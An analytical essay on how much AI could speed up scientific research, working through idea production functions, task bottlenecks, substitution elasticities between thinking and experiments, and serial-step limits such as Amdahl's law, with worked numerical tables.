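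Chips have a much lower β, about 0.2 if λ is 1. Each doubling of transistor density takes only about 15 per cent more research effort than the one before, whereas each doubling of TFP takes between eight and nine times as much. Chip designers still faced fishing out. Density doubled about every two years, so their research effort had to grow by nearly 7 per cent a year, faster than research effort grew in the economy as a whole.

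These results depend on measuring progress in percentages. A team that raises yields by ten bushels per acre every decade becomes less productive by this measure, because ten bushels are a smaller percentage of a larger harvest. In *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review published by the OECD, Clancy found considerable agreement that constant research effort does not produce constant percentage gains. The disagreement is mostly about the cause.

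Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, use evidence from agriculture to question the explanation. Research adds to a stock of knowledge that raises productivity over many later years and can lose value. Comparing each year's spending with the same year's growth can therefore mislead. If spending has recently risen and the benefits arrive decades later, researchers will seem less productive than they are. Long delays would also slow the gains from a sudden burst of research, and the idea production function does not include them.

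*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) offers a more direct challenge. It followed the patents of American firms over 45 years and examined separately how research leads to patents and how patents lead to growth. Patents per unit of research rose. Firms whose patents grew faster still had faster growth in labour productivity, and this link stayed fairly steady. The decline was in the part of growth that patents did not explain. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* gives a popular version of the challenge, suggesting that ideas may have become harder to sell.

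*AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, explains why this matters for AI. If the problem is that each researcher achieves less, adding a very large number of AI researchers would solve it. But if the problem lies elsewhere in the economy, they might produce many more ideas without much more growth.

The evidence from patents is not decisive, because patents vary in how much progress they represent. If the average patent has become less valuable, patents per researcher could rise even as ideas get harder to find. The challenge also matters less for chips, where the measure tracks the technology itself, so slow adoption cannot explain the result. It matters most for the economy-wide β of 2.4, which may reflect both ideas getting harder to find and ideas getting harder to put to use. If it does, that β is too high for forecasting discoveries.

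### What a century in a decade requires

MacAskill and Moorhouse put λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4 into the idea production function to calculate how much research effort would produce a century of progress in a decade. They define normal progress as TFP growth of 1.25 per cent a year, with research effort growing by 4 per cent.

For technology to advance ten times as fast, research effort first has to jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5, which is more than tenfold because of stepping on toes. To make up for fishing out, effort then has to grow ten times as fast as before, at 40 per cent a year, which multiplies it by about 29 over ten years. Multiplying 21.5 by 29 gives roughly 620, so they conclude that a century of progress in a decade needs at least 600 times the present research effort.

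This is somewhat too low because of how growth compounds. A century of progress uses up the same discoveries whether it takes ten years or a hundred, so effort has to grow as much as it would in a century at 4 per cent a year, which is a factor of 50, not 29. This raises the requirement to nearly 1,100. If effort grows at a steady rate with no initial jump, the requirement is about 2,700.

Even the higher figures are much smaller than the growth that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect. Their conservative scenario begins when AI contributes as much to research as people do. It assumes that training runs get no larger, that AI software becomes 2.5 times as efficient each year, and that the computing power available to run AI doubles each year. Research effort then grows fivefold a year, or about 10-million-fold in a decade. They calculate that this would produce more than 300 equivalent years of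 progress. Solving the equation in continuous time gives about 280.

At this scale, fishing out greatly reduces the progress gained from additional research effort. In the aggressive scenario, AI research effort grows by a factor of about 100 trillion over the decade, ten million times more than in the conservative one. By the same equation, that growth would produce about 660 equivalent years of progress, only a little more than twice the conservative figure. Most of the disagreement about how fast AI will improve therefore matters much less for this forecast than one might expect.

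The calculation treats research as if thinking were its only input, so it leaves out the drag from experiments and equipment.

### The first months of a burst

The same equation can show what would happen month by month. Suppose that research effort suddenly becomes m times as large and stays there. At first, the field advances m^λ times as fast as normal. After it has gained E equivalent years, technology is e^(gE) times better, and fishing out has reduced the pace by a factor of e^(βgE). Adding up the progress over t years gives

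equivalent years = ln(1 + β × g × m^λ × t)/(β × g)

For the whole economy, g is 0.0125 and β is 2.4, so β × g is 0.03. If effort rises 1,000-fold and λ is 0.75, m^λ is about 178. One month is a twelfth of a year, so the first month yields ln(1 + 0.03 × 178/12)/0.03, or about 12 equivalent years.

| Time since the jump | Equivalent years gained | Pace compared with normal |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 178 times |
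| 1 month | 12.3 | 123 times |
| 3 months | 28.2 | 76 times |
| 6 months | 43.3 | 48 times |
| 1 year | 61.5 | 28 times |
| 10 years | 133 | 3.3 times |

If the initial pace lasted, the first year would bring 178 equivalent years of progress. Fishing out reduces this to about 61, with only 2.4 of those coming in the twelfth month. Total progress reaches a century after just over three and a half years. Progress would be fastest at the start, when laboratories, regulators and everyone else had had the least time to prepare.

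Twelve equivalent years of progress in a month would correspond to a 17 per cent rise in TFP. We should not expect economic statistics to show that rise within the month, because most firms would need much longer to put the new technology to use. It is more sensible to read the figure as meaning that researchers would have made the discoveries behind such a rise. Even this goes beyond the evidence, because Bloom and colleagues estimated β from decades in which firms had time to adopt new ideas and researchers had time to learn from the results.

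### The same burst in chips and corn

Each field needs its own g and β. In Triulzi and Magee's data, g is 0.363 for transistors per processor and 0.012 for corn yields. Research effort grew by nearly 7 per cent a year in chips and nearly 8 per cent in corn. With λ at 0.75, the steady-growth formula gives a β of roughly 0.14 for chips and 4.9 for corn. The table shows the effect of a 1,000-fold jump in research effort.

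| Field | g | β | Equivalent years in first month | Equivalent years in first year | Improvement in first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | 0.0125 | 2.4 | 12 | 61 | 2.2-fold |
| Chips | 0.363 | 0.14 | 11 | 45 | 14-million-fold |
| Corn | 0.012 | 4.9 | 11 | 41 | 1.6-fold |

Chips and corn gain almost the same number of equivalent years, but the resulting improvements differ greatly in size. After a year, farmers would harvest about 65 per cent more corn per acre, while a processor would have 14 million times as many transistors. That many transistors could not fit on a flat chip of today's size because each would have to be much smaller than an atom. The equation doesn't account for physical limits, and a field can improve at a steady rate for half a century and still be close to the point where that kind of improvement ends.

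The numbers of equivalent years are similar because fishing out enters the formula only through β × g, which equals λ times the past growth rate of research effort. That product is 0.03 for the economy, about 0.05 for chips and about 0.06 for corn. Fields with a high β, such as corn, have usually advanced more slowly than fields with a low β, such as chips.

Fishing out alone would therefore give a fairly even acceleration across fields, at least when measured in equivalent years. The large differences that most forecasters expect must have other causes. The table assumes that AI can increase useful research effort 1,000-fold in corn breeding as easily as in chip design, and that λ is the same in both. Much of a corn breeder's work is growing corn, so both assumptions are doubtful.

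### Why λ is the weak point

Data on past growth provide very little information about λ. While research effort grows by 4 per cent a year, the steady growth rate depends only on the ratio of λ to β, so a λ of 1 with a β of 3.2 fits the record exactly as well as a λ of 0.5 with a β of 1.6. In the first case, researchers rarely duplicate each other's work but use up the easy discoveries faster than in the second, where duplication is more common.

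They give very different forecasts for a sudden burst. The next table repeats the 1,000-fold jump for the whole economy, with the ratio of β to λ held at 3.2.

| λ | β | Equivalent years in first month | Equivalent years in first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 37 | 93 |
| 0.75 | 2.4 | 12 | 61 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 24.5 |

The first-month figure varies 14-fold across the three rows, though all three fit the same history. Bloom and colleagues assumed that λ is 0.75. MacAskill and Moorhouse adopted that assumption and cite some evidence from the economists Charles Jones and John Williams that λ is above 0.5.

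They also cite an argument by the economists Lukas Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu that could imply a λ closer to 1 for AI. The most able people tend to become researchers first, so as the profession grows, its average ability falls. Ekerdt and Wu attribute about half of the apparent stepping on toes to this fall in ability. AI companies can copy their best system as many times as they have computers to run it, so the ten-millionth AI researcher need not be worse than the first. But identical copies may be more likely to have the same idea, which would increase duplication. Kokotajlo and Lifland reduced their own multiplier for a similar reason.

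A larger difficulty is that λ may not be constant. American research effort grew roughly 20-fold in the 85 years that Bloom and colleagues studied, slowly enough for universities to open new departments and researchers to move into new fields. A 1,000-fold jump and a 10-million-fold rise over ten years are both far outside that range. An exponent that describes the effect of doubling a laboratory's staff may be useless for predicting the effect of a 1,000-fold increase.

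The economist Phil Trammell suggested an alternative, which MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss in a footnote. Suppose that extra researchers first take on the work that is easiest to do in parallel. As their number grows, the remaining work is harder to divide, until almost nothing is left for a new researcher to do except wait for someone else's experiment. Growth might then rise with the logarithm of research effort:

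growth rate of A = θ × ln(S)

where θ (theta) is a constant. Trammell's version can match the standard one for small changes. If the units of S make a 1 per cent increase in today's effort raise growth by 0.75 per cent, then multiplying effort by m multiplies growth by 1 + 0.75 × ln(m). The next table compares the two before any fishing out.

| Increase in research effort | Growth compared with normal, if λ stays at 0.75 | Growth compared with normal, logarithmic version |
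|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.7 times | 1.5 times |
| 20-fold | 9.5 times | 3.2 times |
| 1,000-fold | 178 times | 6.2 times |
| 10-million-fold | 178,000 times | 13 times |

The two versions would be hard to distinguish with most data sets when effort doubles, but they differ by a factor of more than 13,000 when it increases ten-million-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse start from normal growth of 1.5 per cent, so 13 times normal is 19.6 per cent a year. This is still above the tenfold acceleration they are looking for, they say, but they concede that the case "no longer seems clear", especially once fishing out is included.

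The concession should probably be larger. Growth reaches 13 times normal only at the end of the decade, when effort has risen 10-million-fold. If effort rises at a steady rate, growth over the decade averages about seven times normal, which gives 70 equivalent years instead of a century. In the monthly example, the logarithmic version with a β of 2.4 gives about half an equivalent year in the first month, compared with 12, and fewer than six in the first year, compared with 61.

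Trammell's version may also be wrong, because it leaves out the possibility that a very large research workforce would reorganise its work, for example by finding new ways to run experiments in parallel. No country has increased its research effort 1,000-fold within a few years, so economic history provides no direct test of either curve. Choosing between them depends on what the extra researchers would do and how much of the work would still have to wait for something other than thought.

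## How much extra intelligence helps when some research tasks stay slow

To design a cancer drug, researchers have to identify a mutation that drives the disease, work out the structure of the protein it affects, find a compound that disrupts the protein, and test the compound in cells, animals and people. AI might do some of these tasks almost instantly and leave others as slow as before. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones offers a model that calculates how much faster the whole project would go, based on three numbers: the share of tasks that machines perform, how good the machines are at them, and the strength of the bottlenecks.

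### Research as an average of many tasks

In the model, the pace of progress is proportional to a kind of average of how much researchers and machines get done at each task:

pace of progress = constant × (average of r^θ over all tasks)^(1/θ)

where r is the output at one task and θ (theta) sets the strength of the bottlenecks. This θ has nothing to do with the constant in Trammell's formula.

If θ is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, so excellent work on one task makes up for poor work on another, as it does when exam marks are added up. If θ is −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which depends mostly on the lowest values. In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2026) compares research to a rocket with a thousand parts, which will not fly without its engine however good the other parts are. Suppose AI became infinitely good at half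 the tasks in cancer research while output at the other half stayed at one. The ordinary average would be infinite, but the harmonic mean would be only two.

The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1/(1 − θ), so a θ of −1 means an elasticity of 0.5. This is the lower of the two values in the first section's example of thinking and experiments.

Jones uses "machine" to mean anything that does a research task in place of a person, from a centrifuge to an AI system. A laboratory gives a task to a machine only if the machine produces more per dollar than a researcher would. The laboratory then divides a fixed budget among all the tasks to make progress as fast as possible.

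### Better machines at the tasks they already do

Suppose that machines become x times better at their present tasks and take over no new ones. The pace of progress then rises by a factor of

(1 − (1 − x^(−b)) × s)^(−1/b), with b = θ/(θ − 1)

where s is the share of research spending that went to machines before the improvement. As x grows without limit, x^(−b) shrinks to zero and the factor approaches

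(1 − s)^(−1/b)

When θ is −1, b is 0.5 and the exponent −1/b is −2. Labour makes up about two-thirds of research spending in American and OECD statistics, so Jones usually sets s to one-third. The limit is then (2/3)^(−2), or 2.25.

| Improvement in machines | Pace of progress compared with before |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.23 times |
| 10-fold | 1.68 times |
| 100-fold | 2.04 times |
| Unlimited | 2.25 times |

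The model gives a value for Amodei's marginal returns to intelligence. For a small improvement, the return equals the machines' share of spending. That share starts at a third, so making machines 1 per cent better speeds up progress by a third of 1 per cent. But as machine work gets cheaper, laboratories spend a smaller share of their budgets on it. After a 100-fold improvement the share is below 5 per cent, and making machines another 1 per cent better speeds up progress by only about 0.05 per cent.

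The limit of 2.25 is the product of two equal gains. Progress becomes 1.5 times as fast because the machine tasks no longer cause delays, and 1.5 times as fast again because the laboratory spends the saved third of its budget on more researchers. The second gain requires laboratories to hire those researchers at today's wages. Jones defends this assumption by noting that research is only about 3 per cent of the economy. The assumption is reasonable for a single laboratory, but if every laboratory got the same AI in the same year, they would all compete for the same scientists. Until more people had trained, the overall gain would be closer to 1.5.

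Even a limit of 2.25 is too high, because laboratories spend much of their non-labor budget on buildings, materials, microscopes and particle accelerators. If AI does only half of the non-human tasks, and the other half improve no further, the limit falls to (5/6)^(−2), or 1.44.

This speed-up would still matter a great deal if it lasted. Jones calculates that if TFP growth rose by a factor of 1.44, from 1.8 to 2.6 per cent a year, people would be about 50 times as rich in 150 years, compared with about 15 times as rich at 1.8 per cent. However, his formulas give only the initial speed-up, and he expects it to shrink over time as new ideas become harder to find.

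### Taking over human tasks

Progress can accelerate much more if AI also takes over tasks that people do now. If people keep only a fraction h of their present tasks and machines become infinitely good at everything else, the limit becomes

(h × (1 − s))^(−1/b)

If AI takes over a quarter of human tasks, h is 0.75. With the same s and θ, the limit is (0.75 × 2/3)^(−2) = 4.

| Share of present human tasks that AI takes over | Greatest possible speed-up |
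|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 75% | 36 times |
| 90% | 225 times |
| 99% | 22,500 times |

The gains accelerate because each task that AI takes over frees people to work on the ones that remain. Increasing the share of tasks automated from 90 to 99 per cent raises the limit 100-fold, so automating the last few tasks matters far more than automating the first few.

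Jones focuses on a tenfold speed-up because the industrial revolution increased economic growth by a factor of 10 to 20. Even with infinitely good machines, AI would have to take over about 53 per cent of human research tasks to reach it. The more tasks AI takes over, the less the machines have to improve. Assuming that machines already do half of all research tasks, they would have to become about 100 times better if AI takes over 60 per cent of the human tasks, about 10 times better at 80 per cent, and 4.4 times better at 100 per cent.

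This means that the number and speed of the geniuses in Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would matter less than the range of work they could do. If more than half of human research tasks require someone in a laboratory, the geniuses cannot make progress ten times as fast with θ at −1. Jones therefore ranks fields in much the same order as MacAskill and Moorhouse, with the largest gains in pure mathematics and software design.

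### How strong the bottlenecks are

All these figures depend on θ being −1, a value from a 2019 paper by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones on team and individual impact in science and invention. They estimated how individual contributions combine into a team's result in each of hundreds of fields. If one member of a pair rates 1 and the other 9, an ordinary average predicts a team result of 5, while a harmonic mean, which corresponds to θ = −1, predicts 1.8. Jones reports that θ was below zero in every field and about −1 in the median field.

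This is good evidence that weak contributions hold research teams back, but much weaker evidence about machines, because Ahmadpoor and Jones compared people with other people. Jones says the same method would work for machines, but a poor co-author and a slow experiment may hold up a project in quite different ways. The best scientists are also not millions of times as productive as their colleagues, so the estimate comes from a far narrower range of ability than it has to cover here. And since −1 is the median, bottlenecks are weaker than that in about half the fields.

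Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023) give a more direct estimate in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*. They measured the stock of equipment and other capital used for research in the United States from 1968 to 2019 and estimated how it combined with research labour to produce patent applications. The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour was 0.7 to 0.8, or a θ between about −0.43 and −0.25. Capital is therefore still a bottleneck, but a weaker one than Jones assumes. They conclude that ideas have not become harder to find, but that the capital needed to find them has become scarce.

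The difference between 0.5 and 0.8 may look small, but it changes Jones's results enormously.

| | Elasticity 0.5 (θ = −1) | Elasticity 0.7 | Elasticity 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit if AI takes over no human tasks | 2.25 times | 3.9 times | 7.6 times |
| Limit if AI takes over 25% | 4 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| Limit if AI takes over 90% | 225 times | 8,300 times | 760,000 times |
| Takeover needed for a tenfold speed-up | 53% | 25% | 5% |

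The conclusion that AI must take over half of human research tasks therefore depends heavily on the assumed elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.8, AI would need to take over only one task in twenty. But an elasticity estimated from half a century of data may be too high for a sudden acceleration, because laboratories had decades to reorganise their work around new equipment.

Jones also has informal reasons for thinking that θ is low. When one mistake can ruin a project, θ cannot be above zero. He adds that progress does not seem to have exploded in fields where machines became vastly better at an important task. His computer takes a minute to invert the matrix for a large regression, which would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists' understanding of the economy does not seem to be advancing ten times faster than it used to. Telescopes and microscopes greatly improved human eyesight,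 but astronomers still struggle to understand dark matter.

These examples suggest that one brilliant tool is rarely enough, but we can't use them to measure θ. Jones concedes in his talk that it is hard to know how to measure progress in economics. Fishing out could also hide a large effect. If a tool made researchers ten times as productive but the remaining problems were ten times as hard, the pace of progress might not change.

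### When more thinking always compensates

MacAskill and Moorhouse assume much weaker bottlenecks. Their main calculation treats thinking as the only input to research, but in a footnote to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* they add physical labour and equipment:

research effort = C^0.7 × P^0.3

where C is thinking and P is the physical inputs. They take the 0.7 from American data on the share of research spending that goes to labour. Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas function, and its elasticity of substitution is exactly one. If the physical inputs stay fixed, doubling the amount of thinking raises research effort by about 62 per cent, and so does every later doubling. More thinking can therefore always compensate for a shortage of experiments, although it takes more and more of it.

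Under this formula, physical limits look manageable. To make technology advance ten times as fast at first, thinking has to increase about 80-fold, which is 3.7 times the 21.5-fold increase needed when thinking is the only input. To keep up the pace, it then has to grow about 43 per cent faster than it would in the thinking-only case. Achieving a century of progress in a decade therefore takes about a 22,000-fold increase, rather than nearly 1,100-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse add a margin of only ten times for experiments and equipment, about half of what their formula implies. But in their conservative scenario, research effort from AI rises 10-million-fold, so on their assumptions the conclusion still holds by a wide margin.

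That result does not hold at an elasticity of 0.5. The next table shows the conservative scenario again, with thinking growing fivefold a year and the same allowances for duplication and fishing out as in the previous section. Physical inputs stay at their starting level and keep their weight of 0.3.

| Elasticity between thinking and physical inputs | Greatest possible pace before fishing out, compared with normal | Equivalent years gained in ten years |
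|---|---|---|
| Thinking is the only input | No limit | 280 |
| 1 | No limit | 170 |
| 0.8 | 37 times | 59 |
| 0.7 | 8 times | 35 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 times | 18 |

The decade brings well over a century of progress if the elasticity is one, but less than two decades' worth if it is 0.5. Faster improvement in AI barely helps at the lower value. Replacing the conservative scenario with the aggressive one, in which AI does ten million times as much thinking by the end, adds about half a year's worth of progress. Much of the disagreement about whether a century of progress could fit in a decade therefore comes from the elasticity, and MacAskill and Moorhouse assume its value without offering evidence.

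The lower rows are too pessimistic in one respect, because if thinking became almost free, laboratories could spend the money they saved on experiments. In Jones's model, a laboratory that put its whole budget into physical inputs could run 3.3 times as many experiments. With an elasticity of 0.5, that would raise the limit on research effort from 3.3 times its starting level to about 11 times. Progress would then be about six times as fast as normal, if the laboratory could buy the extra equipment and labour at today's prices.

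The weight of 0.7 is probably too optimistic, because it counts everything research workers do as thinking, including feeding animals and repairing instruments. If thinking made up only half of research, then under the Cobb-Douglas formula it would have to increase 460-fold to make research ten times faster, compared with 80-fold at a weight of 0.7.

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, trace the wider dispute between economists and AI experts to the same kind of number, in this case how easily the economy's physical and intelligence sectors can replace each other. Their baseline treats the two as complements, with an elasticity taken from labour and capital in manufacturing, which is only weak evidence about thinking and laboratory work. They also cite as support the fact that people with higher IQs are not proportionately more successful,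 but this covers only the range of human intelligence, and success depends on many things besides making discoveries.

Kording and Marinescu also point out that the optimists could be right even if the elasticity is low today, because technology might gradually turn physical tasks into tasks that a computer can do.

### Moving work away from the slow tasks

Both Jones's formula and the Cobb-Douglas one assume that the way researchers use experiments stays the same. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book about the dangers of superhuman AI, argues that sufficiently intelligent systems would change it. The page first grants that slow steps limit the gains from speeding up the others. If a shopping trip takes two hours on horseback and one hour in the shop, a car ten times as fast as the horse cuts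 the total from three hours to 72 minutes, and even an infinitely fast car couldn't cut it below an hour.

But an intelligent researcher can also look for ways to shorten the remaining hour. They may be able to replace a slow test with a faster one, or run many unreliable tests in parallel and combine the results. One experiment might test several things at once, if untangling the data takes less work than running the tests separately. An engineer unsure which of ten theories is true could skip the test and build a device that works under all of them.

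People already replace some experiments with thinking when experiments are expensive. Software developers test constantly because a test costs almost nothing, whereas the engineers of a space probe plan for years and fit as many experiments on board as they can. This does not show that the elasticity is as high as one, since the lower estimates also allow for some replacement.

With an elasticity of 0.5 and unlimited thinking, making progress ten times as fast would require about 6.5 times as many experiments at the start of the decade, or experiments that each revealed 6.5 times as much. That seems possible in many fields. But fishing out makes further progress harder, and by the end of the decade, after a century's worth of progress, keeping up that pace would require more than 300 times as many experiments, or experiments that were that much more informative. In the optimistic biomedical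 scenarios from the first section, physical tasks could run at most about 25 times as fast as they do now. Even at that speed, laboratories would need about 13 times as much capacity, or much more informative experiments.

Neither If Anyone Builds It nor MacAskill and Moorhouse measure how much more an AI could learn from each experiment. The main historical example on the If Anyone Builds It website is the Human Genome Project, which finished two years ahead of its 15-year schedule and $300 million under its $3 billion budget. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, after methods and equipment had improved. The project is good evidence that people can remove a bottleneck once they concentrate on it. But the project as a whole went only about 15 per cent faster than planned, and part of the gain came from better machines, which someone had to design and build.

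Old data can also replace new experiments. General relativity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not, so there was strong evidence for it before astronomers tested it during the 1919 eclipse. According to the website, this suggests that a better reasoner would often need fewer new observations. The argument is convincing for general relativity, where astronomers had already made the crucial measurements, but less so for particle physics, where, as Amodei pointed out, the decisive data are still missing. AI could probably learn a great deal from the world's stored data, but much of that gain would come only once.

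Simulation offers more, because it can remove a task from the laboratory. In Jones's model with θ at −1, once everything else is infinitely fast, the limit is one divided by the square of the slow tasks' share of spending. If that share falls from 30 to 15 per cent, the limit rises from 11 times to 44 times. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect simulations to replace many experiments in biochemistry, materials science, robotics and even the social sciences. If they are right, the benefit would be much more than proportional to the number of experiments saved.

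So far, however, simulations have tended to replace one step of a long process. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shape a protein folds into, but a cell can then attach phosphate groups that change what the protein does. Drug designers still have to study these changes with several kinds of laboratory instrument and then look for a compound that works. Jones expects AlphaFold to help with cancer drugs, but not to make their discovery ten times as fast.

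New tools can also create new work for people. A laboratory that simulates a million materials, for example, has to decide which to make and then find out why some do not behave as predicted. Jones cites the economist Bronwyn Hall, who notes that computers made some central tasks in particle physics vastly faster, but people still do a large share of the important tasks.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect extra experimenters, first people and later robots, who would supply more physical labour. They would help most where a shortage of trained workers limits the number of experiments, and little where researchers are waiting for cells to grow or for time on a particle accelerator.

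Together, these replies make it unlikely that research would stay at an elasticity of 0.5 for a decade of abundant AI. But they do not justify assuming an elasticity of one from the start, because researchers need time to build new instruments and check simulations against reality.

### Measuring the tasks in one field

Researchers could replace some of these assumptions with measurements. Jones suggests starting with AI benchmarks that break research into small steps, such as PaperBench, a 2025 benchmark in which AI systems try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers. Its designers divided the work into 8,316 separately graded tasks and recorded how often people and AI succeeded and how long they took.

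For each task, one would calculate

cost advantage of AI = (successes per dollar with AI)/(successes per dollar with people)

If AI completes a research step for $2 and a researcher completes it for $60, with equal success, the ratio of the researcher's cost to AI's is 30. If a researcher must then spend $58 of working time checking AI's result, the ratio falls to one and AI's cost advantage disappears. AI can take over the share of tasks on which this ratio is above one.

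The best system in the original test could replicate 21 per cent of the tasks. If those tasks made up 21 per cent of the cost of a replication, and AI did them instantly and for free, replication would become 1.6 times as fast with θ at −1. If AI could do tasks making up 90 per cent of the cost in the same way, replication would become 100 times as fast. AI has improved greatly since that test, so the 21 per cent figure is mainly illustrative.

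Counting tasks is not enough, however, because one of the 8,316 steps might take five minutes and another a week. Each step needs to be weighted by its share of the cost. Replication also leaves out the choice of what to study, and it starts from a result that someone has already obtained. Benchmark scores can mislead too, because they are usually simple averages over tasks. An AI system that got 98 per cent of a rocket's design right would score very well on such an average, but errors in the other 2 per cent might make the rocket fail.

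The last number to measure is θ, for which Jones proposes experiments that vary the input to some tasks and record the effect on the whole project. The variation would have to be large to reveal the elasticity. Suppose a team doubles its output on half of its tasks, and the two halves are equally important. The project goes 1.33 times as fast if the elasticity is 0.5 and 1.41 times as fast if it is one. Ordinary variation between projects could easily hide that difference. With a tenfold increase in output on the same tasks, the figures are 1.8 and 3.2.

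## Research steps that must happen in sequence

*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026), an essay for the research organisation Epoch AI, uses the example of a robot factory to explain why extra researchers cannot speed up research without limit. The factory's productivity would not double within ten minutes, however many engineers joined it. Someone has to think of an improvement, build it into the production line and run the line to see what happens. The result determines what to try next, and a large gain usually takes several such rounds. A million engineers could propose a million changes in the first minute, but they would still have to wait for the first test result before they could learn from it.

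A serial step cannot begin until an earlier step has finished, so extra workers do not shorten the wait. A laboratory that is short of microscopes can buy more, but work that depends on the result of an experiment ending next month still has to wait until then.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl worked out how much faster a program runs on many processors if part of it has to run in sequence. The same arithmetic applies to researchers. If n workers can divide a share p of a project among themselves, and the rest is serial, then

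speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/n)

Suppose a project takes one researcher 100 weeks, of which 80 are divisible work and 20 are serial steps.

| Researchers | Divisible work | Serial steps | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 weeks | 20 weeks | 100 weeks | 1 |
| 10 | 8 weeks | 20 weeks | 28 weeks | 3.6 times |
| 100 | 0.8 weeks | 20 weeks | 20.8 weeks | 4.8 times |
| 1,000,000 | Under a minute | 20 weeks | 20 weeks | 5 times |

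The limit is 1/(1 − p), or fivefold, and the first ten researchers achieve most of the gain.

The formula is the same as the harmonic mean in Jones's model, where θ is −1. Jones got higher limits by letting laboratories spend their savings on the slow tasks. That helps when a slow task is short of staff, but not when everyone is waiting for a result.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on how people work with AI, discusses Amdahl's law alongside later results, including John Gustafson's 1988 observation that people with more processors can take on bigger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. Similarly, a million researchers could split into 100,000 teams of ten and complete 100,000 projects in 28 weeks. This would be an enormous gain if the projects were independent, but a much smaller one if each project needed the result of the last. If a century of progress in some field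 included 50 discoveries that each depended on the one before and took at least 20 weeks, those discoveries would take at least 19 years.

The other result is Frederick Brooks's 1975 observation that the effort of communicating grows with the square of a team's size. Ten people form 45 pairs, and 1,000 people form almost 500,000. Large teams become counterproductive even if communication takes much less time than this. If each member adds two hours of meetings and messages to the 100-week project, the best team has about 40 people and finishes in 24 weeks, while a team of four and a team of 400 each take 40 weeks.

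### Replacing rounds with parallel tests

Researchers can sometimes need fewer rounds of testing if they run more tests in each round. Suppose the best temperature for a chemical process is one of a million possible settings, and each test reveals whether the right setting is higher or lower. With one test per round, each result halves the range, and the search takes 20 rounds. With nine tests per round, each round cuts the range to a tenth, and the search takes six rounds. With 99 tests per round it takes three rounds, and with 999 it takes two.

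Halving the number of rounds therefore means roughly squaring the number of tests in each round. Speed rises only with the logarithm of the effort in each round, as in the formula Trammell suggested as an alternative to a constant λ. The example shows how a field could come to follow that formula, though it doesn't prove the formula.

For larger searches, testing every option at once is impossible. Trammell considers an AI model with 10 trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Even if each parameter could take only two values, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models, far too many to store, let alone test.

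Parallel attempts work better when researchers have a short list of approaches and do not know which will succeed. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) gives a mathematical model of the US Air Force's policy of running competing projects in the early, cheaper stages of development. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) found that supporting more approaches pays when success is worth more and when each approach is less likely to succeed. If each approach has an independent 10 per cent chance, ten approaches give a 65 per cent chance of at least one success, and 44 give 99 per cent. Scherer also found that combining parallel and sequential attempts is more profitable. This is partly because a team can stop once something works, and later attempts can use what earlier ones revealed.

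Starting a later stage before the earlier one finishes can also save time, but it can be very wasteful. If nine out of ten designs fail their first test, a company that begins the second test on all ten pays for nine unnecessary tests.

### A ceiling on useful effort

Two identical factories make twice as many robots as one, whereas two teams that make the same discovery have added only one idea. The standard idea production function allows for some stepping on toes, but it still implies that progress can be arbitrarily fast if research effort is large enough. In the essay and the paper behind it, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, Trammell replaces that assumption with a ceiling:

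useful research effort = the smaller of raw research inputs and the amount that researchers can use in parallel

The ceiling depends on what Trammell calls parallelisation technology, which is anything that helps people or AI systems divide research, coordinate it and combine the results. An accurate simulator of the robot factory would count, as does software for managing teams of AI agents. Trammell thinks this technology has usually improved fast enough that research inputs have remained scarcer than the technology. If AI suddenly multiplied the number of researchers, parallelisation technology could become the scarcer of the two.

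The ceiling could be decisive when AI improves AI. Suppose doubling the quality of AI software lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, but each further doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last. Without a ceiling, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before (1.5/2). The table applies these invented numbers to Trammell's three cases, assuming the first doubling takes six months and any ceiling takes effect immediately.

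| Case | Rise in the ceiling with each doubling of quality | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 2-fold or more | 25% less | 23 months |
| Slower explosion | 1.8-fold | 17% less | 30 months |
| Faster but not accelerating growth | 1.5-fold | The same | 5 years |

In the first case, parallelisation technology keeps up with the number of AI researchers and the ceiling makes no difference. In the second, it falls behind, but progress still accelerates. In the third, automation may raise the growth rate, but growth does not keep accelerating. If the ceiling rose only 1.2-fold, ten doublings would take almost 17 years.

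To tell which case holds, researchers need to know how quickly progress gets harder, how strongly it responds to extra effort, and how quickly better technology raises the ceiling. If AI software has improved more slowly than the inputs to AI research have grown, there will be no explosion on fixed inputs, with or without a ceiling. If it has improved faster, whether an explosion occurs depends on the ceiling, which hardly anyone has tried to measure.

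### The steadiness of Moore's law

Steps that must happen in sequence may limit how fast chips improve. Transistor density kept doubling about every two years while the research effort needed to sustain that pace rose more than 18-fold. Perhaps engineers can learn only so much from each generation of chips. They have to make the chips, find out what went wrong and redesign them, and extra researchers cannot do much to shorten that cycle.

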